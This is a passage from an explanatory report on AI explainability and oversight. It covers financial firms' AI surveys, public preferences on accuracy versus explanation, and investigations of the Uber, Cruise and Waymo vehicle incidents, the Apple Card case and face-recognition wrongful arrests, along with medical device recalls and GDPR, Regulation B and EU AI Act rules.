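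Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or had a slow connection. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan and the staff without American licences work in the Philippines. The incident better supports another of the office's points. Companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but here it did not. The software had requested help because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. The incident caused no injury or collision, so it does not count against Waymo in the crash comparison.

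## Surveys of the people who use AI systems or are judged by them

Companies that won't publish details of their AI systems may still share those details with a regulator that reports only anonymous totals. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversee British banks, insurers and investment firms, have surveyed these firms about AI four times since 2019. Such surveys can show what organisations do and how well they think they understand their systems, but not whether they are right.

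### What financial firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives results from 118 firms. The regulators asked each firm how well it understood the AI technologies in its operations, whether built in-house or bought. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported only partial understanding and 34% complete understanding. They said they understood models from outside suppliers less well than their own.

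Of the firms already using AI, 81% (about 72 firms) used at least one explanation method, most often a general ranking of inputs by importance (72%) or Shapley values (64%). Only about 34 firms claimed to understand their AI completely. Even if all 34 used explanation methods, more than half of the firms with such methods did not think they fully understood their AI.

The word "complete" makes the answers hard to interpret. The typical large international bank in the survey had 49 uses for AI and had to give one answer about its understanding of all of them. A bank that has examined its models closely enough to find things it can't explain may answer "partial", while one that has looked less closely answers "complete".

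The firms also reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The share of decisions made automatically could be very different. The online retailer's fraud model, for example, would count as one use, although the software decided about 85% of payments without an analyst.

The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on AI agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents and 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. Among all respondents, 86% used AI in some form,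 up from 75% in 2024, but the regulators caution against comparing the years directly because the survey's respondents and scope changed.

Firms increasingly depend on outside suppliers, which provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. A Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances. The 24% is not comparable with the 34% from 2024, which also covered the firms' own models. Still, 24% is low, and a supplier's assurance is a poor substitute for understanding or testing a system. For example, Epic's own performance figures for its sepsis model were well above what independent researchers measured.

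Survey questions about firms' practices are more useful than questions about their understanding, because a supervisor can ask to see records of the practices. In the 2026 survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had a company-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews.

### A survey sponsored by vendors

In October 2026 the software companies SAS and Microsoft released research on banks' use of AI, carried out with FT Longitude. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the answers of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Of these, 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031, but only 18% said their bank had fully working processes for governing AI. SAS sells risk and compliance software, so it benefits if banks worry about this gap, though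 the gap may well be real.

British firms' short-term plans are more cautious. No more than 9% of firms in the regulators' survey expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. The two results are compatible, since a lot can change in five years, but people's forecasts about their own industry are weak evidence of what will happen.

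In the vendors' survey, 63% of the leaders were willing to use an opaque model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. As Gibson reports it, the question combines three benefits and does not specify their size, what the model would decide or whether a regulator would allow it. Someone who would accept an opaque model for forecasting the bank's cash needs, but never for refusing a loan, could truthfully answer yes.

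Survey results also depend on who responds. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises another global survey, in which lack of explainability ranked among the top risks, but regulators, firms and vendors had distinctly different views of the key risks.

### How people in finance rank explanation

Interviewers can ask people what they meant by an answer. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people who had worked with AI in finance, including executives, developers and regulators. Each ranked five considerations (accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed) and then explained the order. The researchers conclude that accuracy and compliance are preconditions, and that people in finance see a system lacking either as a liability, however easy it is to understand.

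The rankings alone would have been misleading, because a low rank could mean that something was unimportant or that someone had already dealt with it. One participant ranked compliance first and called it "a given anyhow", while others ranked it low because they too took it for granted. Another treated accuracy as secondary because the models banks are allowed to use are already so stable that it was a "solved problem". Evite and colleagues did not analyse the rankings statistically, which seems right for a sample of 20 recruited partly through their own network.

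Ease of understanding mattered most when the participants had to persuade colleagues. One had worked on a credit model in Asia that used unusual inputs, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The business staff were used to regression coefficients and could not follow the SHAP plots, so the participant sorted the inputs by hand into those with a linear, inverse or complex effect. The bank adopted the model, and its credit card business grew by 40%. The categories evidently helped to get the model accepted, but the staff can't have learned much about what an input did from the label "complex".

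Another participant used LLMs to put Shapley values into plain words, which adds a second explanation that may be wrong. A third participant stressed that people have to keep checking such text by hand.

Some of the demand for explanations comes from regulators. One participant said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly", and another, who worked under lighter rules, was rarely asked how the model worked. Most participants were European, and people in finance elsewhere may care less about explanations.

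### What doctors say they would do with an explanation

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked what people would do with an AI system's explanations. They showed nine doctors a mock-up of a patient record system that recommended a drug dose, and five teachers a similar mock-up of a tool for placing students in computer science courses. The buttons did not work, so participants had to say what they expected each one to do and how they would use the information.

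Mansi and colleagues catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions from the interviews. Some actions took place within the system, such as opening a patient's record or messaging another doctor, and others outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. For these doctors, an explanation was partly a guide to whom or what to consult next. The fraud analysts and crime analysts in earlier experiments also wanted evidence from outside the model.

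In their catalogue, Mansi and colleagues also count changes in what people think as actions. They include the answer of one doctor who struggled to name an action and settled on "I think I would trust the application more." By the standard that Orgad and colleagues proposed, greater trust would count only if the doctor then made a different decision.

Fourteen people's descriptions of an imaginary situation cannot show how often anyone would take these actions during a busy shift. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers often disregarded good advice. The catalogue is more useful as a source of predictions to test. If a developer expects that showing a drug interaction will lead doctors to phone the pharmacist, a hospital can test this by counting the calls.

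### Accuracy against explanation

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues argue in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that policy on medical AI should consider how the public values performance and explainability, since more of one may mean less of the other. Researchers have asked the public about this in several ways, and the answers depend heavily on the question.

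In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues describe two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members and lasting five days. The jurors considered three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability, and voted for one in each of four scenarios. In the two healthcare scenarios, most jurors favoured accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* gives their share as 86% to 92%, which would be 31 to 33 of the 36 jurors. In the other two scenarios, jurors valued explainability at least as much as accuracy.

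The jurors who favoured accuracy mentioned more efficient services and the effect of decisions on individuals and society. Those who favoured explanation said it gave people more opportunity to learn and improve their prospects. This may be why the jurors' preferences depended on the setting, since a rejected borrower can use an explanation to prepare a better application, while someone having a stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis.

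Explainability seems to have mattered more than diagnostic accuracy to the dermatology patients surveyed by Haggenmüller and colleagues. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that explainability had 26.6% of the weight in patients' choices and diagnostic accuracy had 20.6%. Among patients who had experience with AI, the weights were 29.5% and 16.0%.

These percentages come from a conjoint survey, in which people compare descriptions of systems that differ in several features at once. From their choices, researchers estimate how much people value each level of each feature. The weight of feature *k* is usually

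$$w_k = \frac{\max u_k - \min u_k}{\sum_j (\max u_j - \min u_j)}$$

where *u_k* is the value people place on a level of that feature, and the sum covers all the features. The weight therefore depends on which levels the researchers include. Suppose a patient values having an explanation at 1 and each percentage point of accuracy at 0.1, and these are the only two features. If the systems on offer are 90% or 95% accurate, accuracy makes a difference of at most 0.5 and has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%. If they range from 70% to 95%, its weight is 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 71%. The patient's preferences are the same in both cases.

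So the 26.6% and 20.6% do not show that patients would accept a worse diagnosis to get an explanation. Other features also received more than half of the weight. Readers need to know the levels to interpret such results, so it helps that *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review of choice experiments, also assesses how well researchers report them.

In the same dermatology research, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor the clinician could trace how it reached its decisions. As summarised, the question did not offer patients anything in return for giving up an explanation, as the jurors' choice did, so it was easy for them to insist on one. The jurors' answers are also better informed because they had five days to think about the choice, but 36 people are too few to give a precise estimate for the country.

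Surveys that force people to choose between accuracy and explanation may exaggerate the trade-off. On several of the clinical and credit datasets described earlier, readable additive models were about as accurate as opaque ones. People who would give up an explanation for a large gain in accuracy might keep it if they knew the gain was half a percentage point. A hospital that wants to consult its patients should first measure the difference in accuracy, then ask whether they would give up an explanation for a gain of that size.

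### What people want and what helps them

Experiments give little reason to think that explanations will help the people who ask for them make more accurate decisions. Schuff and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well people felt they could predict a model and how well they did, so a bank employee who reports understanding a credit model may simply have read a fluent description of it.

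However, many people in these surveys wanted explanations for other reasons. Jurors wanted people to be able to learn from decisions, and people in finance had to satisfy regulators and persuade colleagues. An experiment that counts correct diagnoses does not measure these benefits, so it cannot show that people are wrong to want explanations. It does suggest that patients who want explanations because they expect safer decisions would do better to ask how thoroughly the hospital has tested the system.

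One weakness of surveys is that a false explanation can satisfy people as well as a true one. Researchers could test an explanation of a loan decision fairly easily by asking rejected applicants what they would change after reading it, then running the model on the changed applications to see whether it approves them.

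## Investigations of accidents and wrongful decisions

After a serious failure, investigators can check what people say about a system against its records. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Its operator told American investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and a video service's records showed that her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

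### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 44 mph through Tempe, Arizona, when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when she was about 350 feet away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her from then on.

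| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
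| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. A program needs at least two positions to calculate a person's speed and predict when they will reach a lane, so after each change the software treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough, it predicted that she would move along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

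The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

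Uber had relied on the operator to step in. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and gives her distraction as the probable cause. It also holds Uber responsible, with good reason. Research had already shown that people are very poor at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, even though their checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rules on phone use in less than a year.

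Uber could have anticipated this failure, and partly did. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this with motorised dummies, but its engineers did not design the software to account for it. They also had Volvo's own emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent closed-course test with a dummy, the standard car also avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

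### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's engineers had designed the pullover as a safety measure, to get a car out of traffic after a problem. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the engineering consultancy Exponent's explanation of why it went wrong. The software failed to locate the woman, although one of the car's cameras had her legs in view throughout. It also misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. The car stopped when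 its software detected a spinning wheel, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi could also have avoided the first impact. Nearly five seconds earlier, the software had predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Braking immediately when she landed in the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, would still have prevented any contact.

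Cruise employees called the situation an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence of events was hard to foresee, but the engineers did not have to foresee it. They could have covered this crash and many others with a rule that the car must stay where it is after hitting a possible person until a remote worker has looked. Koopman recommends such a wait. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already dragging the woman it had hit.

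The car recorded the dragging, but the people who needed to know did not find out promptly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. According to the report, staff received a 14-second clip within minutes, but it ended before the dragging. The full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the company's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. Meanwhile, an engineer had worked out what had happened from other data and told colleagues at 3:45.

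More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met regulators that day. Its representatives played or tried to play the video without mentioning the dragging, which officials may not have seen because of connection problems. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators. Its account of when files became available is therefore more reliable than its conclusion that nobody meant to mislead the regulators.

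### Waymo's cars in freeway closures

Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The ban covers driverless testing as well as commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and paused freeway driving in other states too. It then issued the two recalls that Sinkewicz reported, over how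 its cars handle closed lanes and hand-directed traffic.

The department's stated reasons describe what the cars did but not why. It predicted further trouble because cars had kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrective measures. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state. By November, Waymo had ample warning that closures were a weakness, though its low crash rate did not show this because entering a closure is not a crash.

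### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, customers complained on social media that the Apple Card, then about three months old, discriminated against women. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants and analysed data on about 400,000 New Yorkers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *New York State Department of Financial Services Determines Apple Goldman Sachs* (2021).

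FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* reports that the New York State Department of Financial Services looked for intentional use of an applicant's sex and for unequal results. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable outcomes. This comparison takes those characteristics as given, so it would not detect a disadvantage that had already affected women's credit records. Linda Lacewell, who headed the department, said that unequal access to credit persisted and that laws against lending discrimination needed strengthening.

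An explanation of one woman's credit limit could not have settled the accusation, because it would not show what limit a man with the same credit history would have got. The reason her own limit was low could not be found in the analysis of 400,000 applicants. The regulator criticised the companies for poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, according to Banking Dive. The companies had also made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms, a policy they changed during the investigation. They could have anticipated complaints without knowing anything about the model, since people who live together are likely to compare their limits.

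### A wrongful arrest after a face-recognition match

In August 2024, police arrested the wrong man, Robert Dillon, at his home in Florida for trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, some 300 miles away. Face recognition software had compared surveillance footage with stored photographs and returned Dillon as a "93 percent match", according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*.

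A score like this normally measures how similar two images are. It is not the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on how many photographs the software searched. Suppose the software wrongly reports a close match for one in every million innocent people. A search of a database of 10 million people will return about ten innocent people, plus the offender if he is in it. If he is, each of the 11 has only about a 9% chance of being the offender, before police consider other evidence.

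Human review of facial recognition matches often fails because it repeats the software's test. The software picks people who look like the suspect, so an officer who compares the two faces will probably see a resemblance too, and so will a witness who sees the photograph in a line-up. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. The group campaigns on the issue, but the reasoning is sound. A useful check needs evidence other than the face, such as where the person was on the day of the crime. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the police in Dillon's case relied on a restaurant employee who said he was a regular customer.

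Iain Gould's *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026) describes a similar British case. Choudhury lived more than 100 miles from the crime, and his stored photograph was over four years old. Gould, his lawyer, thinks the officers who reviewed the match noticed only that both men looked Asian.

Police forces had anticipated false facial recognition matches. Widely accepted guidance forbids officers to arrest anyone on a match alone, but many have ignored it. The Washington Post obtained arrest records from 40 American police departments, 23 of which had sufficiently detailed records. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* reports that 15 of those 23 had arrested people without independent evidence. The other 17 departments had recorded too little to show whether officers had checked the matches, according to the article's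 text in the AI Incident Database.

### Recalls of medical devices

Medical failures are easier to study in bulk, because the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the agency had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation.

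To study the causes, Ren and colleagues searched American and European databases of problem reports. Among the recalled devices, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, 11 of software faults and 10 of wrong or unexpected output. A device could be counted in more than one group. The problems with use suggest that developers often failed to anticipate how staff would use a device, a failure that a test on stored scans would not reveal.

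However, the databases contained no reports for 22 of the 43, so the causes of about half the recalls remain unknown. A report may also describe a different problem from the one that led to the recall. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so some recalls may have had more to do with electrical or mechanical parts than with AI.

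Better testing might have prevented some of the recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that nearly all these devices reach the market through a procedure that does not require prospective tests on people. Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. The gap narrowed after they adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a risk of recall in the first year of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no difference. Studies can also be reported too vaguely to be useful. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only four of those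 had details of the study's design.

### What was missing

The recalls are too poorly documented to classify, so the table covers only the five individual cases. It shows which elements were missing in each. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Explanation of the model | Testing for the conditions met | Workable oversight | Adequate records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | | Missing | Missing | |
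| Cruise | | Missing | Missing | |
| Waymo on freeways | Not public | Missing | Not public | Not public |
| Apple Card | Missing for customers | | Missing (slow appeals) | |
| Dillon's arrest | | | Missing | |

Only the Apple Card customers clearly lacked an explanation, and they suffered the least serious harm. An explanation of the match would have done little to help Dillon, because a heat map showing that the software had compared the eyes and jaw would probably have made the match more convincing.

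The Uber investigators explained the software's behaviour using its log rather than a post-hoc explanation method. The log was readable because Uber's engineers had divided driving into steps, and the software recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment. A single neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands might leave no comparable record. The log does not show why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, but the investigators only needed to know that the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. Uber changed this, along with the rules on jaywalking and emergency braking. When it simulated the crash with the new software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

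Useful records include the software's intermediate results, what the human overseer saw and did, and the final action. They have to cover enough time, since Cruise's first clips ended too early. Someone also has to review them. Uber already had video of operators using their phones and could have acted on it before the fatal crash.

### Why investigations cannot give rates

Investigators start from failures, so they cannot tell how common failures are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Nobody knows how many arrests police have made after a face recognition match. Nine would be about one in 56 if there had been 500 such arrests, and about one in 1,100 if there had been 10,000. Nine is also probably an undercount, because some people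 never learn that software identified them.

The same problem affects the comparison of causes. A case without good records seldom leads to a detailed investigation, so missing records will look rarer than they are. An explanation that helps a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis prevents the harm that would have led to an investigation. The five cases therefore cannot show that, in general, explanations matter less than testing or oversight.

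The effect of even an obvious cause is hard to measure from a single crash. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without an accident. To measure how much looking away raised the risk, Uber would have had to compare trips that ended in a crash or a near miss with ordinary ones. It had cameras in its cars, so it could have begun that comparison before the crash.

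## Court rulings and official rules on explanation and oversight

An accident investigator can demand a company's records, but a rejected customer usually has to ask for an explanation, and the company chooses what to send unless a court or regulator intervenes. European and American authorities have now specified in some detail what the explanation must contain, but they have done less to establish how to check that it is true.

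### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, based on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK invoked the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

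The Austrian data protection authority sided with CK, and in October 2019 a federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed this right. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, then declared that the company had already told her enough. CK went to court again. According to Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Vienna court noticed that the information sent to CK gave her a particularly high credit rating, but the profile the company had actually generated treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. This suggests that the explanation she received did not describe the decision.

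The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need to understand and check her score. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the meaning of every value in it, and the profiles of at least 25 other people, calculated by the same rule at about the same time. CK could then have checked whether the formula gave the right scores for those people. But disclosing this information would have exposed other people's finances, and Austrian courts regarded scoring algorithms as trade secrets. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR required.

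Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the GDPR's articles entitle people to "meaningful information", while the phrase about obtaining an explanation of a decision appears in a recital, a part of the law's introduction that is not binding by itself. The CJEU settled the argument in favour of a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). The Court reasoned that people need an explanation to use another GDPR right, the right to contest an automated decision. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, some scholars had already made this connection.

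A company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, mentions that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require it.

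Dun & Bradstreet supplied only a score, and the phone operator refused the contract. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, however, the Court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* points out that a scoring company's duties therefore depend on how each client uses the score, which the scoring company may not know.

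A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. Bird & Bird note that the Court gave no criteria for weighing the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access, so companies and customers will find it hard to predict the outcome.

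Two weeks later the Austrian data protection authority warned the trade association for financial service providers in a letter that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Companies have to explain the individual case, and the authority can fine those that do not.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, but CK still has no sure way to check whether an explanation is faithful. An authority with the formula and her data could recalculate her score. Under the Court's procedure for trade secrets, the authority receives this material only if the company claims secrecy, so a company that gives a false explanation without claiming secrecy might avoid the check unless the customer complains.

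### American credit refusal notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

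The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons for a credit denial is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets lenders name a factor without explaining how it counted, so a lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Applicants can usually guess how that factor counted, but they cannot always do so when a model uses hundreds of inputs.

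Lenders also need a way to turn a score into reasons. The commentary describes two methods for scoring systems. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 33 |
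| Debt | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| Credit history | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 73 |

Debt is the main reason under the first method, where the applicant is 10 points behind, and income is the main reason under the second, with a gap of 13. The lender may legally use either method. In a points table like this, the gaps are the applicant's Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the two methods differ only in their reference data. American credit law thus let lenders choose the reference data decades before SHAP existed, a freedom that mathematicians have criticised in SHAP.

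The applicant can't learn from either reason how to get the loan. Matching the debt score of those who just passed would bring the total to 55, and matching the average applicant's income score would bring it to 58, both below 60. The first method is probably more useful because it compares the applicant with people who narrowly succeeded.

For an opaque model, a lender can calculate Shapley values and put into words the factors that hurt the applicant most. The commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two methods it describes. Similarity is easy to check for a points table, but it's unclear what it means for a model in which the effect of income depends on debt.

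The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, said in a 2023 circular on complex models that lenders may not pick the nearest reason from the official sample form if it does not reflect the real one. Massachusetts alleges that Earnest did this. If a lender refuses someone because of what they buy, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the notice may have to specify the kind of goods or shop. The circular was still in force in April 2026. Withdrawing it would not remove the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

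### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. This category covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, and AI for uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring (but not fraud detection), the triage of emergency patients, and some police and border work.

Article 13 sets out what developers must tell the organisations that use their systems. A hospital, for example, must be able to interpret a system's output and use it properly. The developer's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks, which help users predict its behaviour, and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output.

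Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. This awareness may not be enough, since airport screeners missed knives even after researchers had warned them that the detector's frame could be in the wrong place.

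When a system identifies someone remotely by face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Two reviewers who each wrongly accept half of all lookalikes would both accept only a quarter if their errors were independent. But they are comparing the same two faces, so they will often make the same mistake, and the true figure could be close to half.

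Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people who believe that a decision based on a listed high-risk system has significantly harmed them ask the organisation to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only to uses on the list, and critical infrastructure is excluded even though it is listed. A patient whose scan was misread by an AI medical device would not normally have this right, because such devices are generally not on the list.

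It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026) therefore argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that it does not cover credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. Under the directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment whenever it involves automated processing of their data. The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on such processing.

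| Law | When it applies | What the organisation must explain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Which personal data it used, and how |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most listed high-risk systems, if no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
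| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, with or without software | The specific principal reasons |

Amendments in 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, so nobody can yet judge from experience how well these duties work.

### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors focus more on whether a bank understands and controls its models than on the individual borrower. From 2011, American guidance asked banks to have informed people, other than a model's builders, test the model and challenge its assumptions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced that text. It puts more emphasis on matching the checks to a bank's size and risks, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

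The new guidance leaves out AI agents and generative AI such as LLMs. It therefore covers a bank's credit model but not an LLM that turns the model's output into a refusal letter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the one of the agencies that supervises national banks, announced that the agencies would first ask for information on how banks use such systems (OCC 2026). A commentary in American Banker argues that banks' existing legal, audit and compliance departments have to fill the gap, and asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

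U.S. bank supervisors began asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. Routine examinations now cover AI governance, outside suppliers and "kill switches" for shutting systems down, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026).

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) followed on 4 November, with a framework for the agency's examiners. "Super intelligence" is the American government's new term for AI, and the framework covers ordinary banking software as well as anything more advanced. Its main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

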